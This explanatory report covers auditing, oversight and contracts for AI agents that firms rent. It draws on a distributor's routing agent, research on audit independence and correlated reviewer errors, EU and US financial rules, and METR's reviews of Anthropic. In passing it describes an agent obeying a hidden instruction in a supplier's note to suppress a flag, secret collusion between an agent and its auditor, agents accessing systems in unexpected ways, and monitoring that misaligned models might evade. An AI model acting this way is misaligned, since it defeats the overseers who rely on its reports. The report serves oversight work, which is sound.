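Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult even when everyone agrees that something failed. Researchers look for what *CoLFA* (2026) calls the decisive error step, the earliest wrong step that played a decisive part in the outcome. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a language model that screened the logs directly. On the hand-crafted part of a standard benchmark, the model identified the right agent in 53% of cases but the right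 step in only 19%. On the automatically generated part, the figures were 42% and 29%.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an improvement, a filter that picks out suspicious steps before a model judges them. Across six methods, the filter raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent responsible and 7.7 for identifying the step. But these benchmarks assume that each failure has one decisive step, and the van's case may not have one. The agent ignored past orders, the hospital ordered late and the manager's screen showed too little, and changing any of these might have saved the delivery.

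Software can reliably find the first step that broke a written rule. In the van's case no step did.

### What published designs describe

Besides a trace, the distributor needs a point at which someone can stop the agent, a check that does not depend on the agent, a way to repair mistakes, and a way for the people affected to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined how clearly 63 public documents about agents described these things. They were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks.

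| What the documents described | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Where someone or something can stop an action before it takes effect | 6 | 40 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

Under the criteria, asking the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task did not count as repair. The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, and it did not describe a working agent.

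These counts describe public documents, so they cannot show how many firms lack such controls. Researchers writing about a coding agent have little reason to explain a complaints procedure, and a company may keep its procedures private. Shi and DiFranzo also chose detailed technical documents, and one person categorised them. Judging by these counts, a supplier's technical documents will probably explain what the agent can do but not who can stop it, so a buyer would need to ask.

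Dutta and Moharir scored the 13 open-source agents in their study on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and found that the agents kept weak records. The score covered logging, how long records last and how well they resist tampering. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, the highest of the three types, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0, the lowest. They devised the scale themselves, so the low scores matter more than the exact numbers.

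Records also have to reach the people who need them. Suppose the agent stops giving a driver weekend shifts, which pay more. An engineer can find all the relevant assignments in the trace, but the driver sees only a rota with fewer shifts and has no reference number to quote and nobody to ask. Shi and DiFranzo therefore distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to someone responsible and to a procedure that can change the outcome.

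### Grading an auditor's independence

The distributor could ask its supplier, its own internal audit team or an outside firm to examine Tuesday's records. Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for agents, because an outside auditor may use the same model as the agent or work from logs that the supplier could have edited. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three matters.

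| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or supplier, because they control the logs |
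| 2 | A separate organisation that the firm pays | At most a cloud provider | The supplier, but only by inventing records before anyone seals them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No AI components; repeatable rule-based checks use a separate source of data | Someone who has broken the protected hardware |

The nightly timestamp would help the distributor reach grade 2 for evidence if each record also had a signature. Grade 3 requires attestation, in which a protected part of a processor certifies which program produced a record. This stops the supplier from inventing records, but a certified program can still make bad decisions.

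The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness is enough to produce an undeserved clean report. A captured auditor may approve a false report, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support a false account. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0.

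Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared components at 1 if the supplier does not disclose which components its product uses. A firm that rents an agent from such a supplier therefore cannot get an audit above grade 1, whoever the auditor is. They also require that the final opinion be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it.

Taking the lowest of an audit's three grades as its overall grade loses information. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule on all 64 combinations of grades in a mathematical model. It gave an audit too much credit in 27% of combinations, compared with 92% for averaging the grades. But audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from finding nothing in the worst case to finding about half of the faults, so a buyer should ask for all three grades.

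### Good evidence about half the day

The three grades don't measure how much of the agent's work the records describe. If the software that exports the distributor's logs stops at 10,000 rows, the file can omit half of Tuesday's entries and still have a valid signature, a valid hash and an outside timestamp.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that this happened at a company that kept hashes of web pages at 3,413 public addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Nobody had tampered with anything, so better security would not have helped.

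Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to have a separate declaration of scope that states whether the observation finished, what set of events it came from, and what was left out and why. Without one, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. For the truncated export, that means the first 10,000 assignments.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Adding a second reviewer can help a firm catch faults that the first one misses, but it helps less if both miss the same faults.

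Let the agent miss a fault with probability a and the reviewer with probability b. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability a × b. Otherwise the result also depends on the correlation r, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss the same faults. A yes-or-no event with probability a has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)), so the definition of correlation gives:

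chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the agent misses 10% of faults, the reviewer misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, then 5.6% of faults are missed by both, compared with 2% if their misses were uncorrelated.

The same reasoning applies to a whole panel. Give each of n reviewers a score of 1 for a missed fault and 0 for a caught one, and let v be the variance of each score. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the panel's average score is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m unrelated reviewers has variance v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many unrelated reviewers the panel is worth:

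n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 unrelated ones, nine to 1.8, and any larger number to less than 2.

Measured correlations between models are not far below that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 judges with unrelated errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been unrelated, the expected number was below one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

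The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes reasonable, but differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Kohli estimates that the human annotators were worth 5.79 effective votes on the same questions, so people also share errors, but much less than the panel's members do.

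Several of those models are now old, but newer ones may not be more varied. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites the finding that larger and more accurate models have more correlated errors. Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but mixing families did not remove the models' shared blind spot.

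| Reviewers | Worth at r = 0.26 | Worth at r = 0.39 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than giving them different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a study of 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when they had independent sources. At the distributor, three models reading the same out-of-date stock count will all agree that warehouse 9 has room for another ten pallets, so a photograph of the shelves would be more useful than a fourth model.

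### Blind spots and hard cases

The effective number of reviewers measures how precise their average opinion is, not how often they all miss the same fault. That frequency depends on why their misses coincide.

Safety engineers have long used a model of common-cause failure for this, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditors. Each component that the agent and its reviewers share has some chance of making all of them miss a fault. If these chances are g₁, g₂ and so on, and the components fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

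g = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…

Suppose a shared model hides 6% of faults from everyone who uses it, and a shared connection to the stock system hides 3%. Then g is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97, or about 8.8%. Adding reviewers who use both components cannot reduce the share of missed faults below that.

Misses can also be correlated without shared components, because some faults are harder to spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Toeda, who replicated their calculations, compared two explanations for the same data. Under both, each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is about 0.44.

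| Reviewers | All miss, if they share a blind spot | All miss, if some faults are harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

A firm that pays for nine reviewers instead of two gains almost nothing if the reviewers share a blind spot, but if some faults are just harder to find, the extra seven will catch most of what the first two miss. Results from pairs of reviewers cannot show which is the case, so the firm would have to plant faults and count how often three or more reviewers all miss the same one.

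A reviewer that uses no AI, such as a short program that compares each driver's certificates with the van they are driving, cannot inherit the blind spots of the agent's language model. But it may rely on the same data as the agent, and if the certificate database is a week behind, both will accept an expired certificate. If the same manager wrote the agent's instructions and the program's rules, both may contain the same mistake. Even people working separately are less independent than they seem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

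### Two audits of a purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to an agent that matches invoices with orders and delivery notes and flags anything that does not fit. It might miss a duplicate invoice with changed bank details, or obey a line hidden in a supplier's note telling it not to raise a flag. An operator might also rewrite the log afterwards. (They include secret coordination between the agent and its auditor as well.)

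In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes a monthly report on its own work, and all three grades are 0. In a second, the firm's internal audit team runs another agent from the same model family on the supplier's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is still 0. In a third, an outside firm uses another developer's model and a rule-based matching program on attested records. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

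The calculation starts from 100 faults that the agent has missed, and assumes that each AI reviewer misses 10% of all faults.

| | Internal audit, same model family | External review, different components |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a reviewer's misses with a common cause | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Faults that the reviewer misses for the same reason as the agent | 90 | 5 |
| Remaining faults | 10 | 95 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses one of these for another reason | 1.1% | 9.5% |
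| Faults caught | 9.9 | 85.9 |
| Chance that the auditor reports what it catches | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Faults reported | 5.9 | 77.3 |

Of the hidden instructions the agent missed, the internal audit reports 5.9% and the external review reports 77.3%. The external review does better on duplicate invoices, reporting 90%, because the matching program always catches them. It also reports 90% of rewritten logs, while the internal audit reports none, because someone who can edit the log can remove every sign of the edit.

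Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the common-cause shares and the reporting probabilities rather than measuring them, and say that no one should quote the results as detection rates for a real system. When they varied the two inputs behind the 5.9%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% looks optimistic because its common-cause share of 0.05 comes from the top of the range for deliberately varied industrial electronics, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander infer about 0.46 for AI models from different developers. With that value, the figure for the external review would be 45.8%.

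The model also leaves out checks by people. It represents the internal audit team only as the chance that someone passes on the second agent's findings. A real team that opened 50 invoices and rang the suppliers might find many problems that neither agent had noticed.

The comparison still helps a firm decide what to improve first. Outside auditors who used the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records would report 8.9% of the hidden instructions the agent missed. The firm's existing internal team, if given different components and attested records, would report 51.6%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a firm should find out which model its auditors use before it pays for more prestigious ones.

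### The cost of closer examination

Examining an agent more closely costs money, and investigating the alarms may cost more than running the reviewing model. Suppose a second model checks all 20,000 of the distributor's daily assignments at a cent each, for $200 a day. It catches 10 of the 20 real faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound assignments, or about 200. Someone then has to investigate 210 alarms. At three minutes each, that takes ten and a half hours and costs $315 at $30 an hour. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to an hour and a half.

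A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots can slightly increase the share of faulty assignments among those that go out, for example by stopping 200 sound assignments and none of the 20 faulty ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to report their false alarm rate alongside the faults they find, although their own model has no term for false alarms.

Drivers have a different objection, because the records that would explain the van's journey also show where its driver was all morning and how long she stopped for lunch. A thorough trace would record the working days of all 400 drivers in detail. Shi and DiFranzo cite research finding that records kept for accountability can change how people work, increase surveillance and provoke resistance. They recommend giving each group its own view of the same event. A driver could see why she lost a shift, and an auditor could see which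 rule applied, but managers could not browse drivers' lunch breaks.

Sealing every record would make this worse, since records that nobody can alter are also hard to delete. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest sealing only those that an auditor would base an opinion on. The distributor could also keep personal details in a separate file, put only their hash in the permanent chain, and delete the file after a fixed period. That period has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. For example, a driver may need a couple of months to realise that she has lost her weekend shifts.

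Human reviewers can sample what rule-based software and a model from another developer have let through, instead of reading the whole trace. Brömme would also have people occasionally check an auditing agent's findings against the original records, because a faulty auditor can produce a signed and timestamped report that is wrong. People would still need to review every decision that nobody can undo. If the distributor makes 40 such decisions a day and each review takes four minutes, this would take less than three hours.

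The four minutes are of little use if the reviewer reads only the agent's summary. When the duty manager approved the van's move, she knew from the summary about twelve frozen orders at warehouse 9. She could also have learned, from a separate query of the order history, that the hospital orders every Tuesday.

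## What suppliers, contracts and regulators provide

If the hospital claims compensation for the missed delivery, the distributor cannot reply that another company built the agent, because the hospital's contract is with the distributor. Regulators apply the same principle to outsourcing in general, holding a firm responsible for the results of work it pays others to do.

Finance has developed this principle furthest. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on draft guidelines for third-party risk management* (2025) summarises the European position that the people who run a bank stay fully accountable for everything it does, including outsourced work. Because they would otherwise be accountable for systems they had no right to examine, European rules list rights that a bank must obtain from its suppliers.

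### What a bank can demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to the computing services that banks, insurers and investment firms buy. Suppose a bank rents the same agent as the distributor, to roster branch staff and schedule cash deliveries. *Frontier AI and DORA*, a guide for suppliers by the law firm Goodwin, lists what the contract must cover: incident notices, business continuity, the return of data, termination, cooperation with regulators, audits and inspections, and subcontracting. If the agent supports a function the bank considers critical or important, the supplier must also take part in security tests that imitate real attackers.

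The bank also needs an exit plan for such a function, and DORA requires a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. That period protects the bank if the supplier doubles its price. It would not have helped in June 2026, when a government order stopped Anthropic from supplying two of its models. To keep operating through such an order, the bank would need a fallback that its staff had rehearsed.

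If 200 banks each used their inspection rights to spend a week at the same supplier, the supplier would have about four teams in the building all year. The EU therefore lets banks pool their audits and send one team. The pool can afford specialists that a small bank could not, but anything its team misses stays hidden from all 200 banks. The team also examines only what the banks have in common, not how each bank has set up its own agent.

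In July 2026 the EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, jointly issued the *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026). It addresses cyber risks from the most advanced AI models, such as tools that find and exploit weaknesses in systems that many firms share. According to Goodwin, it imposes no new legal duties on suppliers. It encourages firms to keep an inventory of their IT assets, including AI components, and to assess how these depend on one another. This would show the bank which of its systems stop when the agent does, but not the details it needs to coordinate its branches, such as that the one beside the market needs a second cashier on Saturdays.

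Supervisors can also examine some suppliers themselves. EIOPA (2026), the insurance supervisor, mentions continuing and planned oversight under DORA of computing suppliers critical to the financial system. This has the same appeal as a pooled audit, but a public authority runs it.

The European Banking Authority finalised separate guidelines for other services on 18 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that these cover checks before signing, audit rights, continuing oversight and detailed exit plans for critical functions. The authority has not yet set a start date but plans to give firms two years to bring existing contracts for critical functions into line.

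DORA covers an agent that the bank rents directly, so these guidelines matter when an agent comes as part of another service. For example, a security company might use an agent to decide which guard attends which branch. The bank may not have considered the software when it hired the company, but if a critical service effectively depends on the agent, the bank should record the agent's supplier in its register. No supervisor would oversee the security company directly, however important it became. DLA Piper's *From outsourcing to third-party arrangements* (2026) identified this gap in the draft guidelines.

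From March 2027, new rules will require UK financial firms to report serious operational incidents, and many will also have to tell regulators about their important outside suppliers. A regulator could then discover that dozens of firms rely on the same AI agent, which no single firm could easily find out alone.

### What an inspector can find without reading the model

A right of inspection lets the bank's auditor into the supplier's offices, but the supplier's engineers probably cannot explain why the model sent a particular cashier to a particular branch either.

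Much of what customers lack, though, is ordinary paperwork. When the distributor's agent stopped giving drivers more than nine hours' work, the distributor could not tell whether the model was misreading data, was following a new instruction or had been replaced by a cheaper one. An inspector who could read the supplier's system prompt and its list of recent changes might find out in an afternoon. If nothing had changed, she could have the same requests rerun with different shift data to see which fact led to the nine-hour limit.

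| Auditor's question | What an inspection can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Logs that the supplier holds | Events that nobody recorded |
| Why did it do it? | Instructions, model versions and repeated runs | What inside the model produced the choice |
| Would another decision have been better? | Very little | Almost everything, because the answer depends on the firm's own customers and staff |
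| What will it do in new conditions? | Test results, past incidents and planned changes | Behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested |

DORA requires a bank to check that its auditors have the skills to examine technically complex services. A workable interpretation is that auditors must know which claims their evidence can support, since no bank could rent an agent if its auditors had to understand the model fully. For example, an auditor can usefully confirm that the supplier tests every new version before release, but that finding does not justify certifying the rosters.

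### The gap in American guidance

American banks have less guidance. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes principles for developing, testing and monitoring models, including those a bank buys. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

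The guidance splits the work of rostering a branch in an odd way. It covers a statistical forecast of Friday's customer numbers, which counts as a model, but not an agent that uses the forecast to decide who works that day.

The gap is smaller than it looks because the guidance is not binding even on the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. All banks must still operate safely and soundly, and under separate guidance from 2023 they are responsible for activities they outsource. An examiner could therefore object if an agent kept leaving branches unstaffed. But the bank has no agreed good practice to follow on matters such as how thoroughly to retest an agent after an update.

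The regulators had a reason to wait, since detailed advice about the agents of April 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn. They planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about how banks use AI, including agents. Such a request only collects views, so any resulting guidance would take longer.

### When sharing out work becomes a high-risk use

Outside finance, the EU's AI Act has the broadest rules, and it puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses in employment include allocating tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits, monitoring or evaluating workers, and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. Some coordination therefore counts as high-risk, depending on what the agent takes into account. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to the distributor.

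| What the agent does | High-risk as employment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moves pallets between warehouses | No | It makes no decision about a worker |
| Gives a route to the nearest free driver with the right certificate | Probably not | Location and certificates are not obviously behaviour or traits |
| Gives the awkward routes to drivers it rates as slow | Yes | It allocates work by past behaviour |
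| Scores drivers for a manager who decides on dismissals | Yes | It evaluates performance, even though a person decides |

An agent could move from the second row to the third without anyone intending it. If it can read old delivery times, it may begin to favour drivers who finished early, while still giving the reason "nearest driver with hours to spare". A firm that cannot inspect how its agent chooses may not know whether the high-risk rules apply. Keeping drivers' past times out of the agent's data would be a simple precaution, though it would make the agent's plans somewhat worse.

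The Act calls a firm that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities.

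People can also ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. The driver who lost her weekend shifts might use this right to find out which data and rules went into the decision. The distributor could not honestly promise her more than that, and it might be unable to tell her even that if the supplier held the logs.

Suppliers of high-risk employment systems generally assess their own products against the Act's requirements, so a high-risk label does not mean that an outsider has examined the product. A deployer can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. If the distributor bought a general-purpose agent and used it to rate drivers, it might legally become the system's provider and would then have to document and assess the system itself.

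An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. The EU's data protection law already gives people rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

### What an audit of the supplier can conclude

None of these rules lets an ordinary customer examine the company that developed the model. The distributor has to rely on other people's findings, so it should know how far a given audit went. The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* help because each comes with an example of a conclusion that an auditor could defend. The table paraphrases these conclusions. Its last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026, which for the third and fourth levels assumed large investments starting soon.

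| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's practice may differ from its documents | Already |
| 2. Moderate | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Systems that the auditor did not sample may be worse | Early to mid-2026 |
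| 3. High | The auditor can see every major training run, and none exceeded the agreed limit in secret | Someone may have compromised the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Evidence from the hardware confirms that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | The company may have found an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. At both levels the company under audit may pay the auditor, but from the third level up someone else must pay.

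The levels cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. None of the four conclusions is about planning deliveries, but unreliable performance counts as unintended behaviour, so an audit might well reveal something that matters to a distributor. The paper deliberately leaves out the gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, which is one of the main dangers for a firm that may have to take the work back.

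Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. When a supplier's sales material includes a certificate, a buyer can check which version of the system the auditor examined and when. A certificate that names no version is little evidence about the agent that will be running next month.

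### What METR could see at Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section covers the danger that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) could cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is less access than even the lowest assurance level calls for. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

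Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

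Limited capability is weak reassurance for a customer. It becomes weaker as models improve, and an agent that cannot cause a catastrophe could still leave a hospital without supplies.

METR then gained much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the change on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

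METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, was done with high access and concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so nobody can tell how much better access contributed to the second review's sharper finding. But an evaluator who had read only the company's report would have had much less basis for disputing it.

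METR had better access to evidence than its readers did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its readers have to trust it much as readers of a company's accounts trust an auditor, but accounting has long-established standards for what counts as good evidence, whereas much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

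A review may also be out of date by the time it is published. The November review assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared 113 days later. If a supplier updated its model every 60 days, the distributor would receive such findings after at least one update.

### Auditors by the end of December

More outside auditors are due soon. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

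The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the government agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

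The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in unexpected ways in July.

But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company would meet the December deadline whether its auditor ran three weeks of tests or spent months with internal records. A customer should also check whether its supplier is one of the six companies that signed. Microsoft, which makes Copilot Studio, did not sign.

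### Why a good audit of the supplier is not enough

The refrigerated van could still have left warehouse 7 even if every audit of the distributor's supplier had confirmed that the model was the version the supplier claimed, the security was sound and the engineers followed their procedures. This is because the distributor, not the supplier, decided what the agent could propose and what the duty manager saw on her screen.

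*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole from examining one part. Its examples concern AI developers, but they apply at least as well to customers. The same model can behave differently after someone connects a new tool, changes a filter or switches to another data source. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A supplier may also run many versions of its product, some adapted for particular customers, so an audit of the best-known version may not cover the one the distributor rents.

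| Claim | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is the version named in the contract | The supplier |
| The supplier tests new versions before release | The supplier |
| The agent cannot send away a warehouse's last refrigerated van without approval | Whoever runs the harness |
| The list of drivers' certificates is up to date | The distributor |
| The hospital usually orders on Tuesdays | The distributor |
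| The next version will still plan sensibly around all this | Nobody, until someone tests that version on the distributor's data |

The distributor needs the last claim most, but neither company can establish it alone, because the supplier has the new version and the distributor has the data. Their contract therefore has to require that the new version be run on the distributor's data before it starts directing vans.

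### What a standard contract leaves out

Standard contracts rarely do this. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) argues that many were written when software did only what people told it to do. The law firm advises on such contracts, so it has an interest in finding gaps in them, but the terms it describes are familiar from other business software.

Suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. For an agent, this disclaimer can extend to its actions. If suppliers promise to cover third-party claims at all, they usually cover only intellectual property disputes. They exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. They also make the customer responsible for obeying the law. Many contracts give the customer no right to see logs, pause the agent or get the supplier's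 help in an investigation.

A hypothetical example shows how these terms combine. A distributor pays $400,000 a year for its agent. A fault in the model leaves frozen medical supplies in an unrefrigerated van, which costs the distributor $250,000 in spoiled stock and $100,000 for emergency hauliers. The hospital claims $350,000 and then switches to another distributor, which costs the first one $800,000 in profit. The four losses total $1.5 million.

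| Terms of the contract | Most that the distributor could recover |
|---|---|
| The supplier takes no responsibility for the agent's actions | $0 |
| It takes responsibility, but excludes customers' claims and lost profits; limit of one year's fees | $350,000 |
| The same exclusions; limit of three years' fees | $350,000 |
| Only lost profits excluded; limit of one year's fees | $400,000 |
| Only lost profits excluded; limit of three years' fees | $700,000 |
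| No exclusions; limit of three years' fees | $1,200,000 |

Raising only the limit gains the distributor nothing, because the exclusions have already removed the larger losses. If one exclusion is removed but the limit stays the same, the distributor gains only $50,000, because the limit then caps the claim. A buyer therefore has to negotiate the limit and the exclusions together.

Better terms may still not be worth their price. If a loss like this has a 2% chance of happening in any year, moving from the first row to the fifth saves the distributor an average of $14,000 a year. Paying a supplier $50,000 a year for that change would be poor value, unless a single loss of this size could ruin the distributor. Insurance might be cheaper, but some insurers have sought to exclude AI risks, so the distributor should check that its policy covers what an agent does.

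One advantage of liability over insurance is that a supplier that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to reduce them. This works only for faults the supplier can prevent. It would be unreasonable to expect a software company to pay because the distributor forgot the hospital's Tuesday arrangements, and a supplier that accepted such terms would have to charge every customer for them.

### Terms worth asking for

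Before it could claim compensation, the distributor would have to show that the fault was in the model and not in its own data. Contract terms that give it the evidence to do this are therefore worth securing before terms on compensation.

| Term | What the distributor could ask for | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A nightly copy of the full trace, in a documented format | Investigate a missed delivery without waiting for the supplier |
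| Notice of changes | Thirty days' warning of a new model, system prompt or tool, with the old version still running | Run the new version in the shadows first |
| Incident reports | Word within 24 hours of any serious fault, including faults at other customers | Look for the same fault in its own plans |
| Help with investigations | Replays of disputed decisions on the version that made them | Tell a fault from a policy |
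| Control | The right to pause or overrule the agent at any time | Stop a chain of errors early |
| Exit | The return of its instructions, notes and records, and six months of continued service | Move to a rival without starting again |

Reports of faults at other customers could be especially valuable. Suppose each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a particular fault each day. The distributor would go nearly three years, on average, before encountering it. A supplier with 200 customers would see a case about every five days, and could warn the other 199 after the first. Customers may object to a supplier discussing their accidents, but the supplier can describe the fault without naming the company.

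Suppliers have reasonable objections to some of these terms. Waiting thirty days to repair a security hole would be dangerous, so urgent repairs need an exception, with an explanation to customers on the same day. Suppliers also cannot afford to keep old versions running indefinitely for every customer. A fixed overlap of a month or two would limit that cost and still let the distributor test a new version on its own routes.

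The terms a customer gets will depend largely on its bargaining power. Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay large sums or buy a tailored agent may get better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf products may not. It expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, as they did when businesses moved to renting software online. A regulated bank can also tell its supplier that it is not allowed to sign without audit rights, an argument the distributor cannot make.

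If the supplier will not negotiate, Clifford Chance suggests giving the agent less authority, for example by requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. The distributor would make a few dozen decisions a day somewhat more slowly, but it would not need the supplier's agreement.
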